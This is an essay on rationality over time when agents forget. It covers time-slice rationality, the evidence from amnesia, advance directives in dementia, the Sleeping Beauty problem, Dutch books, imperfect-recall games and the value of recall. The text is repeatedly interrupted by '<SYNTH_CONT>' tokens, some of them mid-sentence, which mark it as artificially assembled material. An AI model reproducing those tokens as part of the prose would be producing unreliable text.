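In *A Reply to the Synchronist* (2016), Abelard Podgorski accepts Hedden's internalism but argues that it doesn't lead to Hedden's conclusion. He compares Hedden's reasoning to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. At any instant an arrow occupies one place and doesn't move, so Zeno concluded that it never moves. But motion happens over an interval. Podgorski thinks some requirements of rationality are like a policeman's order not to move, which nobody can break in an instant. Your perspective over an interval consists of your mental states during that interval, so an internalist can accept these requirements.

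He thinks they apply to processes such as reasoning, in which earlier mental states cause later ones. In one of his examples, your friend Minnie is a liar who loves to break promises, but she is superstitious and always keeps those she makes on the thirteenth of the month. Today is the thirteenth, and she promises to come to your party. You take a moment to form the belief that she will come, and at the instant you finish, you forget the date.

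Your evidence at that instant suggests that she won't come, so Hedden's view implies that you should believe she won't. Podgorski replies that to form that belief on time, you would have had to ignore excellent evidence while you still had it. You can't respond to a loss of memory before it happens. He allows that after the loss, you may have to give up your belief that she will come.

In another example, a woman reasons from some evidence to a conclusion. A second woman starts the same reasoning, but lightning strikes her halfway through and makes her forget it. Lightning also strikes a third woman and happens to put her brain into the state of someone halfway through that reasoning, and she then reaches the conclusion. The first half of the second woman's experience, followed by the last half of the third's, contains the same series of mental states as the first woman's. But only the first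 woman formed a belief because of her evidence, and Podgorski thinks this matters to whether she was rational.

This also gives him an answer to Hedden's question about why psychological connections should matter. They are causal connections between mental states, and his requirements apply to causal patterns of mental states. A rule about processes can therefore apply to Lefty even if no one has settled whether she is the same person as Pre.

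Hedden doesn't find these examples convincing, but says he could accept requirements on reasoning if they derive from requirements on time-slices. Reasoning would then be good because it tends to give people the right attitudes at each moment. *Doxastic Processes and Responsibility* (2015), a chapter of his book, describes reasoning as a "self-help tool" for agents with limited minds and says a theory of ideal rationality need not cover it.

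Lenman thinks this concedes too much. He imagines Professor Lucky, who picks all her beliefs and decisions at random and, by coincidence, gets them all right. If reasoning matters only as a way of getting the right attitudes, she has no use for it and should count as perfectly rational. Lenman thinks she obviously isn't. Hedden distinguishes between rational attitudes and rational agents, so he can reply that her attitudes are rational although she is not. But most people who ask whether an agent is rational want to know about more than her attitudes.

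*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that a theory of rationality needs at least one rule for reasoning over time, a requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. This requirement bears more directly on past decisions. For example, someone who has decided to spend the summer in South Korea should at some point think about flights.

Neither proposal does much to explain how a decision could bind an agent who has forgotten it. You can't fill in the details of a plan if you don't know you have one. Podgorski's rules might protect someone who walks to the kitchen for scissors and forgets on the way what she went for. Nobody can fault her for the step she was taking when she forgot. But if she keeps walking for another minute, she needs some other reason, because the process that began with her decision has ended. Podgorski's rules could still bind her to the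 decision only if it went on influencing her mind after she forgot it.

### What amnesia leaves behind

People with amnesia provide some evidence about how much of an agent remains after memories of past choices are lost. The best-known case in this debate is K.C., a Canadian man who suffered severe brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981. He kept his general knowledge but couldn't recall any event from his own life or imagine events in his future.

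In *A Preliminary Case for Amnesic Selves* (2012), the philosopher Carl Craver argues against the view of some philosophers and psychologists that a person with amnesia like K.C.'s would be stuck in the present and barely an agent. K.C. knew facts about himself, including his personality, and understood what other people thought and felt. In a 2012 study by Donna Kwan, Craver and colleagues, he chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. He valued rewards less the longer he would have to wait for them, much as healthy people do, although he couldn't picture himself receiving them.

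Craver's argument challenges the view that agency requires remembering one's past. It fits better with Korsgaard's view that agents have to treat their future as their own, since K.C. apparently could. But it doesn't show that his forgotten decisions had any authority over him. He could value money he would receive next year and still have no way of knowing what he had decided last week, unless someone told him or he had written it down.

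A choice might still affect what someone likes after they have forgotten it. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that after people choose between two things they like about equally, they tend to rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted in a way that doesn't fit one's attitudes. This explanation seems to require that people remember the choice.

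*Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* (2001), by Matthew Lieberman and colleagues, tested whether a choice can change people's preferences when they do not remember making it. A small group of people with amnesia and a comparison group ranked a set of art prints, made choices among them, and later ranked them again. The people with amnesia remembered little or nothing of what they had chosen, but their rankings shifted towards the chosen prints as much as the comparison group's did, so the choice seemed to have changed their preferences anyway.

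Keith Chen and Jane Risen described a flaw in this design in 2010. Suppose you like one print at 7 out of 10 and another at 5, but on a distracted morning you rate both at 6. When you have to choose, you will probably pick the one you like more. If you then rate them again more accurately, the gap between them will have grown from 0 to 2, even though your preferences never changed. The choice revealed a preference that the first ratings missed. People with amnesia would show the same pattern, because it doesn't require memory. To correct for this flaw, researchers can compare these results with those of people who rate everything twice before they choose.

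Mariam Chammat and colleagues took account of this problem in *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Depends on Episodic Memory* (2017). Healthy participants changed their ratings only for items that they correctly remembered choosing or rejecting. Activity in the left hippocampus, a region involved in recalling events, changed just before these shifts. Patients with amnesia did not change their ratings for items they had forgotten choosing or rejecting.

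The later study is more convincing because it corrects for an error that could have produced the earlier result. Studies of amnesia usually have few patients, though, so finding no effect doesn't rule out a weak one. The later study also concerns only one kind of trace that a past decision might leave. People with severe amnesia can learn new skills and habits without remembering the practice, so a choice that someone repeats often may well influence her even after she has forgotten every time she made it.

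Even if Lieberman and colleagues were right, the trace they reported would be a poor way for a decision to bind anyone. If a patient now likes a print more, her reason to choose it is that she likes it, and she would have the same reason if a drug had caused the change. The trace carries no information about what she decided or why, so she can't use it to hold herself to the decision. If Abraham woke at the mountain with a slightly stronger wish to obey, he would be acting on a present preference, which even a strict defender of separability would allow.

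### Directives for a self with dementia

Advance directives raise the issue in medicine. A competent person writes one to say how she wants doctors to treat her if she can no longer decide for herself. By the time it applies, a patient with dementia may have forgotten writing it and be unable to understand it. Her doctors and family hold the record of her decision, so the question is whether it binds them on her behalf. That is partly a moral question, which a theory of what is rational for a single agent can't settle alone.

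Ronald Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993) gives the best-known defence of honouring the earlier decision. His example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who read mysteries without following the plot and painted the same picture again and again. A medical student described her as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin supposes that years earlier she had signed a document asking doctors not to treat any other life-threatening illness she might get once she had dementia.

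Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or a song, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life as a whole go well. Margo still has experiential interests, but she can no longer form opinions about her critical interests. When she could, she judged that living on with dementia would make her life worse. Dworkin concludes that respecting her autonomy means following her earlier directive and letting her die, even though she is enjoying herself.

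This argument requires the happy patient and the woman who signed the document to be one person, with a single life for the document to be about, but it doesn't require her to remember anything. Rebecca Dresser questions that premise in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), because the disease may leave so little psychological connection between the two that it is unclear why one should control what happens to the other. She also questions the policy of following such directives, since people often write them with a poor idea of what dementia will be like and can't correct the mistake later. Many people also care less about the overall shape of their lives than Dworkin assumes. Dresser argues that doctors should give priority to the patient in front of them, and that Margo's life is plainly worth living to her.

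Dresser's point about information doesn't depend on any theory of identity. A directive is partly a prediction about what an experience will be like, and the patient's present behaviour may be better evidence of that than the prediction was. If she expected misery but is content, someone who treats past decisions only as evidence would give the directive much less weight. But if she accurately foresaw her contentment and rejected it anyway, her happiness is no evidence that she made a mistake, and the disagreement with Dworkin is about the directive's authority.

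Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between them in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argues that many patients who have lost their grasp of their life as a whole can still value things, which is more than wanting them. Someone who values an activity thinks it is worth doing and would consider it a mistake to stop caring about it. One of her examples is a patient who took pride in helping with a research project because he thought it was important science, and looked down on the games at his day centre. Jaworska thinks that carers should respect such a patient's present values, even if they conflict with his earlier ones, and help him to act on them. Dworkin's argument has more force if a patient can no longer value anything.

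Her test is useful because carers can apply it without deciding whether the patient is still the same person or asking what he remembers. A patient who has forgotten his directive may still be capable of overruling it. The difficulty is telling a value from a strong desire in someone who can barely speak.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands ruled on a harder kind of directive in April 2020. A 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease had signed a written request for euthanasia, but its wording left some doubt about whether she wanted to choose the moment herself. By 2016 she could no longer discuss the request coherently. Her doctor judged that she was suffering unbearably, put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and ended her life. The woman got up during the procedure, and her family held her down. Prosecutors charged the doctor with murder, but a lower court acquitted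 her.

The Supreme Court let the acquittal stand. It held that a doctor may act on a written request from a patient whose advanced dementia prevents her from expressing her will, as long as the other legal conditions for euthanasia are met. If the request is unclear, the doctor may interpret it using what else is known about the patient's wishes. But the patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and the doctor must watch for words or behaviour showing that her situation differs from the one she had in mind when she signed.

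Under the ruling, a forgotten decision can replace a present request, which is more than Dresser would allow, but the patient must still be suffering. If Margo had asked for euthanasia instead of refusing treatment, a Dutch doctor couldn't have carried out her request while she was still happily painting.

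## What to believe about choices one cannot remember

When the absentminded driver reaches an exit, he could have a perfect map of the highway and still not know whether he has already made the same choice at an earlier exit. A choice he can't remember gives him no guidance, but he still needs a view about whether he made one, because his payoff depends on it. Philosophers call this a self-locating belief, meaning a belief about where, when or which observer one is, rather than about what the world is like.

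The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga made famous in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the procedure in advance, and all the wakings feel the same to her. "Thirders" think that when she wakes up, her confidence that the coin landed heads should be 1/3, while "halfers" think it should be 1/2.

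### One third or one half

Elga's argument for 1/3 starts from the three situations Beauty might be in: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, and Tuesday after tails. She can't tell the two tails wakings apart, so she should consider them equally likely. Suppose someone then tells her that it's Monday. The researchers don't need the result until Monday night, so they might as well toss the coin then. She should give a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet an even chance of landing heads. The two Monday situations are therefore equally likely too, so each of the three has a probability of 1/3.

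Frequencies seem to support the answer of one third. In 1,000 runs of the experiment, there would be about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so about a third of all wakings would follow heads. But the coin would still land heads in about half of the runs, and a halfer can ask why Beauty should count wakings rather than runs.

David Lewis argued in 2001 that Beauty should still give heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes up. She gives it 1/2 on Sunday, when she already knows that she will wake up at least once without knowing what day it is. She learns nothing new about the coin when she does, so she has no reason to change her mind.

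This is a simple and appealing argument, but it has an awkward consequence. Lewis divides the other half evenly between the two tails wakings. If someone then tells Beauty that it's Monday, ordinary updating raises her confidence in heads to

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3,

even if the researchers haven't tossed the coin yet. Kai Draper and Joel Pust showed in 2008 that a bookmaker could exploit this. On Sunday he pays her 51 cents for a ticket that will cost her $1 if the coin lands heads. On Monday he tells her what day it is and sells the same ticket back to her for 65 cents. She loses 14 cents however the coin lands.

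"Double halfers" avoid this loss by staying at 1/2 even after they learn that it's Monday. To do this, they have to give up ordinary updating on what day it is.

Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, counts thirders as the majority in the published debate and offers a new argument for their answer. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both mornings, however the coin lands. While dreaming, she can't tell which day it is, and the day doesn't depend on the coin. So she should assign probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations of day and result. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out Tuesday after heads, and the other three combinations get 1/3 each.

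Lewis's followers accept ordinary updating when Beauty learns that it's Monday, so they can't easily reject it here. They could reply that a Beauty who dreams is in a different situation from one who doesn't, but it would be strange if her confidence in heads depended on whether she had been dreaming. Double halfers can resist more easily, because they already reject this kind of updating.

Michael Titelbaum raised a different problem for double halfers. Suppose a friend rolls a die to decide whether Beauty will see red paper on Monday and blue paper on Tuesday, or the other way round. The colour gives her no evidence about the day or the coin. But double halfers typically start with whole histories of the experiment and eliminate the ones that don't fit the evidence. If Beauty sees red paper, she can eliminate the history in which the coin landed heads and Monday's paper was blue. Three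 equally likely histories remain, and the coin landed heads in only one of them, so her confidence in heads should fall to 1/3. Blue paper would have the same effect, and it's hard to believe that seeing a sheet of coloured paper could matter this much.

The usual complaint about thirders is that they change their minds about the coin without learning anything about it. Milano replies in *Bayesian Beauty* that a standard Bayesian framework can represent the problem, and that the thirder answer then satisfies the usual principles. The arguments for 1/3 seem better overall, but a Beauty who accepts that answer can still make bad decisions.

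### The price of a ticket

Suppose that every time Beauty wakes up, she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. On Tuesday she won't remember whether she bought one on Monday, but both payments come out of the same bank account. How much should she be willing to pay?

Judged from Sunday, the answer doesn't depend on any self-locating belief. If the price is x and her policy is to buy, she gains 1 − x after heads and loses 2x after tails. On average she gets

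½(1 − x) − ½(2x) = ½ − 3x/2,

so she breaks even at a price of 1/3, or about 33 cents.

When she wakes up, her answer also depends on which decision theory she uses. Under causal decision theory, she counts only what her present act will cause. Buying a ticket now won't cause her to buy one on the other day, so she considers this ticket alone. Under evidential decision theory, she also counts what her act indicates about her other acts. She reasons the same way each time she wakes up, so if she buys now, she can be confident that she also buys at the other waking, if there is one. She therefore expects to pay twice if the coin landed tails.

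Let h be her confidence in heads. A causal Beauty values the purchase at h − x, so she will pay up to h. An evidential Beauty values it at h(1 − x) − (1 − h)(2x), so she will pay up to h/(2 − h). The highest prices they will pay are:

| | Thirder (h = 1/3) | Halfer (h = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Evidential | 1/5 | 1/3 |

The causal thirder and the evidential halfer both reach the best price. The causal thirder gives tails extra weight in her beliefs because there are two tails wakings, while the evidential halfer gives it extra weight in her decision because she would pay twice. The evidential thirder makes both adjustments, so she is too cautious and refuses a 25-cent ticket that would have earned her an average of 12.5 cents per experiment. The causal halfer gives tails no extra weight, so she buys the ticket at 40 cents and loses an average of 10 cents per experiment.

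Christopher Hitchcock showed in 2004 that a bookmaker can guarantee that Beauty loses money if she is a causal halfer. On Sunday she bets $15 on tails, and at each waking she bets $10 on heads, all at even odds. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice. She thinks each bet is fair, but she loses $5 either way. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. The bookmaker sleeps and wakes when Beauty does and takes the same drug, so that he isn't just exploiting better information.

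A similar scheme works against the evidential thirder. On Sunday she bets $15 on heads at even odds, and at each waking she risks $20 to win $5 if the coin landed tails. She also loses $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

The philosopher R. A. Briggs argued in 2010 that the other two combinations are safe from Dutch books, as long as Beauty bets the same way whenever her situation seems the same and her bets give her no evidence about the coin. A halfer and a thirder can therefore have the same betting record, so a good record doesn't show whether Beauty's belief is right. Some halfers also deny that a Dutch book would show they are irrational. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that a halfer Beauty can be vulnerable to one without being irrational.

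The evidential halfer's safety also depends on what she takes her choice to be evidence of. In *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, Conitzer (2015) constructs a variant in which evidential decision theorists are sure to lose, whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument assumes that an act can be evidence about what one would do in a different but "symmetric" situation.

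Titelbaum's coloured-paper example shows how this can cause trouble. Suppose Beauty is an evidential double halfer and sees red paper, so her confidence in heads falls to 1/3. She has no reason to treat the colours differently, so if she buys a ticket now, she can expect to buy one when the paper is blue too. She therefore still expects to pay twice after tails, and will pay at most 20 cents per ticket, although the highest price worth paying, judged from Sunday, is still 33 cents. The causal thirder avoids this problem because she ignores what she would do on seeing the other colour.

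### Best plans and worse ones

These results extend well beyond one bet. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study any finite decision tree in which a single agent forgets things. They call a plan an equilibrium if the agent would never want to depart from it at any point it might reach by following it. Building on work by Oesterheld and Conitzer from 2022, they show that:

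- the best plan judged ex ante is always an equilibrium for an evidential double halfer;
- every equilibrium for an evidential double halfer is also an equilibrium for a causal thirder.

So neither agent has a reason to abandon the best plan after making it. For the causal thirder, one can see why from the driver's problem. His average payoff of 4p − 3p² changes at a rate of 4 − 6p as p, his probability of continuing at each exit, increases. When he reaches an exit, a causal thirder thinks that continuing is better than leaving by

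(4 − 6p) / (1 + p),

where 1 + p is the average number of exits he reaches. This is zero at the best plan, p = 2/3, so he has no reason to change it. Tewolde and colleagues prove that this connection holds in general. A causal thirder who considers changing one choice is, in effect, checking whether a slight change to the whole plan would improve it.

This also explains how a causal thirder can get stuck with a bad plan. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a driver who earns 6 if he passes two exits and leaves at the third, and nothing otherwise. A causal thirder who plans to leave at every exit earns nothing, but he has no reason to change his plan, because if he continued once he would still leave at the next exit. An evidential halfer would realise that continuing now means continuing at the other exits too. He would prefer to continue with probability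 2/3 at each exit, which earns him 8/9 on average.

An evidential halfer can still settle on an inferior plan if he can tell his decision points apart. In the two-button case, pressing right twice is worth more than pressing left twice. But if he makes one choice in the morning and the other in the afternoon, pressing left both times is an equilibrium for him too. This holds however much pressing right twice is worth, so an equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

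Having matching beliefs and decision rules therefore keeps an agent from abandoning a good plan but doesn't help it find one. To find the best plan, it has to compare whole policies, and Tewolde and colleagues show that this is computationally hard in general. The 2024 paper points out that some artificial agents face these problems. For example, a driving assistant might take over whenever a human driver makes a serious error, but not be allowed to store any information about the driver. According to the paper, such an agent should judge its choices by how they affect the ex ante value of its plan.

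### Whether the driver's paradox needs thirders

In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) argues that the driver is tempted to abandon his plan only if he is a thirder. Every trip includes at least one exit, so a halfer who reaches an exit can't rule out any of the three ways his trip might end, and he keeps the probabilities he gave them at the bar. He therefore still expects 4p − 3p² and prefers p = 2/3.

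A thirder gives double weight to the two trips that include a second exit. His expected payoff is

(8p − 6p²) / (1 + p),

which is highest at about 0.53, the figure that Milano and Perea recommend, so he wants to change his plan.

Both calculations assume, as an evidential decision theorist would, that whatever the driver chooses now, he also chooses at the other exit. A causal decision theorist instead holds the other choice fixed at a 2/3 chance of continuing, which changes the results. A halfer then gives a probability of 2/3 to being at the first exit. Continuing is worth 2 there and 1 at the second exit, which averages 5/3. Leaving is worth 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, which averages 4/3. So a causal halfer would rather continue for certain, and if he did this at every exit he would always end up at the motel. A causal thirder has no reason to depart from 2/3.

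Schwarz recognises that the causal version is a problem. He suggests that the driver can't hold fixed what he expects to do at "any" exit while he considers changing his present choice, because "any" exit includes this one. But the driver can still hold fixed what he does at the other exit, as Aumann and his colleagues do, so the conflict remains.

Schwarz's claim is therefore too strong if the paradox is that the driver wants to change his plan, because causal halfers want to do so as well as evidential thirders. It is more plausible if the paradox is that the value of the same plan rises from 4/3 at the bar to 1.6 at an exit. An evidential halfer doesn't have to accept this rise, but a causal thirder does, even though he keeps to his plan.

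### Deciding without self-locating probabilities

If different beliefs can lead to the same bets, perhaps Beauty doesn't need those beliefs to decide what to do. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) proposes working out what she should do from the ordinary probability that the coin lands heads and how much she cares about herself at other wakings.

Armstrong relies on three principles. An agent can commit itself to a later choice, as long as its later self remembers the commitment and has the same preferences. How a decision problem came about makes no difference if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. And if the agents' choices depend on each other in the same way in two problems, with the same results for each agent, the agents should choose the same way in both.

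The first principle settles the usual case. On Sunday, Beauty can commit herself to a price for both wakings, because she will remember Sunday each time. (On Monday she couldn't commit herself to anything on Tuesday, because she will forget.) The price then depends on what she wants:

| What Beauty cares about | Highest price for the heads ticket |
|---|---|
| The total gained at all wakings | 1/3 |
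| The average gained per waking | 1/2 |

Caring about the average may seem less odd in another version Armstrong considers, in which Beauty does not exist on Sunday. A machine creates one person if the coin lands heads and two identical people in separate rooms if it lands tails. If each buys a ticket after tails, two people lose x. Someone who wants people to be well off on average would count this as a loss of x, not 2x. A price of 1/2 can therefore be right for her, although it would be a mistake for someone who pays for both tickets from one bank account.

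Selfish people are harder to classify. Suppose Sleeping Beauty and Snow White are the two possible people, and after heads each is equally likely to be the one who exists. If Sleeping Beauty cares only about herself as that particular person, she should pay up to 1/3. If she cares about whoever has her present state of mind when there is only one such person, she should pay up to 1/2. The same issue arises for an ordinary Beauty who doesn't care about a day she will forget. So in Armstrong's theory, forgetting can change what she should do by changing whom she cares about, even if it doesn't change what she believes.

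Armstrong introduces "self-confirming linkings" to cover agents who aren't identical. A linking is a restriction on which combinations of choices the agents could make, and it is self-confirming if it holds when they all believe it. Two identical agents who believe they will choose alike will do so, but if they believe they will choose differently, they will both act on this belief in the same way and prove it false. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same, and then maximizes its expected utility.

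Armstrong regards this as a version of updateless decision theory, so it faces similar objections. A causal decision theorist may not accept that Beauty should treat her choices as linked, and Armstrong admits that the third principle seems to assume this. The theory also leaves the original question open, because it gives Beauty no answer if she has no bets to make and just wonders how the coin landed. Armstrong thinks it shouldn't give one, because probability is the wrong tool for such cases.

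### Whether any answer is compelling

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose you wake up without an alarm and don't know what time it is. You woke up only once, so each possible time belongs to a different way the world might be, and facts about your sleep can make some times more likely than others. Adlam calls this superficial self-location. In pure self-location, you could know everything about the world and still not know where in it you are. For example, if Beauty knows that the coin landed tails, she knows that both wakings happen, but she doesn't know which one this is. Adlam argues that in pure cases no consistent assignment of probabilities is more rational than any other.

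The first part of the argument is about betting. Suppose scientists make five copies of a sleeping person and give them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. For a year they feed each copy in proportion to her number. The copies then wake up, and each bets on which number she has before she can learn anything about her body. They all think alike, so they make the same bet. If they want as many copies as possible to win, they should bet on 1. If they care about each copy in proportion to her mass, they should bet on 10, because that copy will have more than half the total mass. Their odds therefore express how much they care about each copy. Adlam adopts the term "caring measure" for this.

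The second part is about the principle of indifference, which Elga used when he gave the two tails wakings equal probabilities. Adlam thinks this principle works for dice because it usually matches the symmetry of the physical process that produces the result. But no process puts Beauty in one waking rather than the other. It also isn't obvious which possibilities she should treat as equally likely. If the Monday waking lasts three hours and the Tuesday waking lasts one, she could give Monday a probability of 1/2 by counting wakings or 3/4 by counting hours.

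The argument about betting is convincing. Suppose Beauty knows that the coin landed tails, and at each waking she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if today is Monday. If she buys both times, she wins once, so she breaks even at 50 cents per ticket. That break-even price follows from her caring equally about every dollar, whatever she believes about the day.

The argument about belief is weaker. Suppose that, knowing the coin landed tails, Beauty is 99% sure that it's Tuesday. She will be equally sure on Monday, when she is badly wrong. To defend her belief, she would have to treat an error on Monday as much less important than an error on Tuesday. People can have reasons to care less about money on some days, but it's hard to see why being wrong should matter less on a Monday. Adlam allows that the aims of belief may be more constrained than practical aims, but points out that no experiment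 could then show which probabilities are right. People can still have good reasons for a principle they can't test by experiment. The example with the different lengths of waking is a better objection, but it only shows that more than one answer may be reasonable.

Adlam mostly leaves the Sleeping Beauty problem aside, because it combines uncertainty about the world with uncertainty about one's place in it, but suggests that the argument favours double halfers. Rejecting the principle of indifference isn't enough to get this result. Let t be Beauty's confidence that it's Tuesday and the coin landed tails. If she accepts the other half of Elga's argument, that the two Monday situations are equally likely, her confidence in heads must be

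(1 − t) / 2.

This probability is 1/3 if t is 1/3, and 45% if t is 10%. It is below 1/2 unless she is certain that it isn't Tuesday. To stay at 1/2, she also has to reject ordinary updating when she learns what day it is. Adlam thinks this is natural in pure cases, because if no rule determines these probabilities, no rule determines how to change them. But the arguments about betting and indifference don't establish this further step.

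### Conditioning on everything remembered

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) tries to answer the question without any special rule for self-locating beliefs. Neal proposes using all your evidence, including every detail of your memory, but leaving out words such as "I" and "now". Beauty would then reason from the fact that, at some waking, someone with exactly her memories hears exactly the barking she hears, rather than from "I am awake and hear a dog barking".

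Suppose that any given waking has a small chance e of containing exactly her present experiences and memories. After heads there is one waking, so the chance that they occur is e. After tails there are two, so the chance that they occur at least once is 2e − e². Her confidence in heads should therefore be

e / (e + 2e − e²) = 1 / (3 − e).

Real wakings differ in countless small ways, so e is tiny and the answer is almost exactly 1/3. But if the two wakings were identical in every detail, e would be 1 and the answer would be 1/2. Suppose that the wakings are otherwise identical, but that Beauty flips a coin of her own a few times at each waking and remembers the results:

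| Flips she remembers | Confidence that the researchers' coin landed heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 10 | 33% |

Her flips have no connection with the researchers' coin, but the more of them she remembers, the closer her confidence gets to 1/3. If she forgets them an hour later, while she is still awake, it should return to 1/2. It is normal to lose confidence after forgetting relevant evidence, but it is strange that the results don't matter here. Any sequence of flips would have had the same effect.

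An essay called *Anthropics* objects that this makes Neal's method inconsistent over time. Before her first flip, Beauty is at 50%, but she knows she will be at 40% afterwards, whichever way the coin lands. If she can predict this, it's hard to see why she should wait for the flip before changing her mind. In practice, she would notice so many details as soon as she woke up that she would hardly ever be in this position.

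Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, finds that Neal's method works well in small finite cases but runs into problems in a sufficiently large multiverse. With enough observers, someone will almost certainly have exactly Beauty's memories however the coin landed, so the fact that someone has them is no longer evidence about the coin. A defender can reply that an experiment in one laboratory shouldn't depend on what exists in distant galaxies, but then needs a principled way to exclude distant observers.

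The flips also affect what Beauty will pay for her ticket. If she is a causal decision theorist and the wakings are identical, Neal's method leads her to pay up to 50 cents, which is too much. If she flips her coin ten times first, she will pay up to about 33 cents, which is the right limit as judged on Sunday. But if she forgets the flips before the researchers offer her the ticket, she will overpay again. If she is an evidential decision theorist, she will pay the right price without flipping. But after ten flips she will pay only about 20 cents, which is too little, if she thinks she would make the same choice after any other sequence.

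## Whether an agent that can lose its record is coherent

Beauty can overpay for her ticket just because she has forgotten some coin flips. Whether that makes her incoherent depends on whether coherence means avoiding a sure loss, keeping to one's own best plan, or acting as if maximizing a single utility function. An agent that loses its record may fail at one of these but not the others.

### Forgetting what one turned down

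In the Single-Souring Money Pump, Thornley's rule keeps an agent with a preferential gap from ending up with A-, but only if the agent remembers turning down A. Suppose it picks at random whenever it has a gap, and forgets with probability r, before the second offer, that it turned down A. To end up with A-, it has to swap A for B, forget, and then swap B for A-. The chance of this is

½ × r × ½ = r/4.

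If r is 0.2, the agent has a 5% chance of ending a pair of offers with a worse version of what it started with. If the agent always forgets, the chance is 25%, the same as if it had no rule. With r at 0.2, an agent that faces 20 separate pairs of offers like this has a 64% chance of this happening at least once.

An agent with complete and transitive preferences doesn't need to remember what it rejected. If it likes B at least as much as A, it prefers B to A-, so it refuses the second trade. If it prefers A to B, it refuses the first. Its preferences settle the choice between B and A-, whereas only history can settle that choice for an agent with a gap in its preferences. But an agent with complete preferences still needs to remember its evidence. An executive who forgets how weak her forecast was may finish a project she ought to abandon, even if her preferences are complete.

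Forgetting also makes the gap in the agent's preferences easier to detect. With a good memory, the agent may look as if its preferences were complete. Without one, it may trade A for B and then B for A-, even though it prefers A to A-. No utility function fits that behavior, because the two trades would require A- to have at least as much utility as A.

This gives defenders of completeness a better argument than the original money pump, because real memories fail. The agent can protect itself by deciding in advance to keep B whenever someone offers it A-. It then needs no memory of its past choices, and it never acts against a preference. But it will also refuse A- when it started with B and never turned anything down. If it adopts enough rules like this, it will act as if its preferences were complete, so an unreliable memory gives it a practical reason to act that way.

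### Which kinds of forgetting are harmless

An agent that maximizes expected utility can forget a lot and still follow its best plan. Suppose you hide a key under the left-hand flowerpot, as you planned, and then forget where you put it. You can still find the key if you can work out your plan again.

Game theorists call this kind of forgetting A-loss recall. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) defines it as follows. If the agent can't tell two histories apart, then either it took the same sequence of actions in both, or it took a different action in each at the same earlier information set. This means that anything the agent has forgotten can be traced to forgetting one of its own actions.

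Under this condition, an agent that chooses well at each point also carries out the plan that was best ex ante. Someone who follows a definite plan takes only one of the possible actions at the earlier point, so she can rule out every history that contains a different one. (Choosing well here has to mean choosing the whole of the remaining plan, because an agent that considers one choice at a time can still settle on the worse pair of buttons in the two-button case.)

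Forgetting what chance did is more harmful, and in the game with the two envelopes it makes you want to abandon the best plan. Čermák and his colleagues give a similar example in which the best plan is worth almost 2.5. Another plan is worth only 2, but an agent that checks each choice separately finds nothing wrong with it.

Forgetting your own actions can also cause trouble when you have an opponent. If a thief is looking for your key, it's best to hide it under a flowerpot picked at random, but then if you forget which one you picked, your plan won't tell you. Čermák and colleagues discuss a two-player game with A-loss recall that has no equilibrium when players must randomize separately at each decision. They prove that deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for doing so would also provide fast methods for many other problems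 where none is known.

The agent with a preferential gap has trouble even without an opponent. It can work out that keeping A and swapping A for B were both acceptable plans, but it can't infer from this which one it was following. It has forgotten only its own action, and forgetting that wouldn't harm an agent with complete preferences and a definite plan.

### What forgetting costs

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure the cost of forgetting with a ratio:

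value of recall = (payoff with perfect recall) / (payoff without it).

The value of recall is the best payoff an agent could get if it remembered everything it once knew, with no other added information, divided by the best payoff it can get with its actual memory. The absentminded driver's best plan is worth 4/3, and he would get 4 if he remembered passing the first exit, so his value of recall is 3.

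Berker and his colleagues prove that if an agent is on its own and plans optimally, forgetting can cost it something only through absentmindedness or chance. They illustrate each with an example:

- Lenny has to choose left for the first half of his turns and right for the second half, and he forgets everything after each turn. He gets 1 if he succeeds and 0 if he makes a single mistake. The best he can do is toss a coin every time, so with ten turns he has a 1 in 1,024 chance.
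- Dory sees chance pick one of n equally likely options, and has to name that option twice. She gets it right the first time, then forgets it, so her chance of success is 1 in n.

Recall is worth a factor of 1,024 to Lenny and a factor of n to Dory. For absentminded agents like Lenny, we can find a simple upper limit on the value of recall by supposing that the agent randomizes in the proportions in which the path to the best outcome uses each action. The driver gets home by continuing once and leaving once, so he would continue half the time and get home a quarter of the time. Recall therefore can't be worth more than a factor of 4 to him. If a problem involves both absentmindedness and chance, the limits for each multiply.

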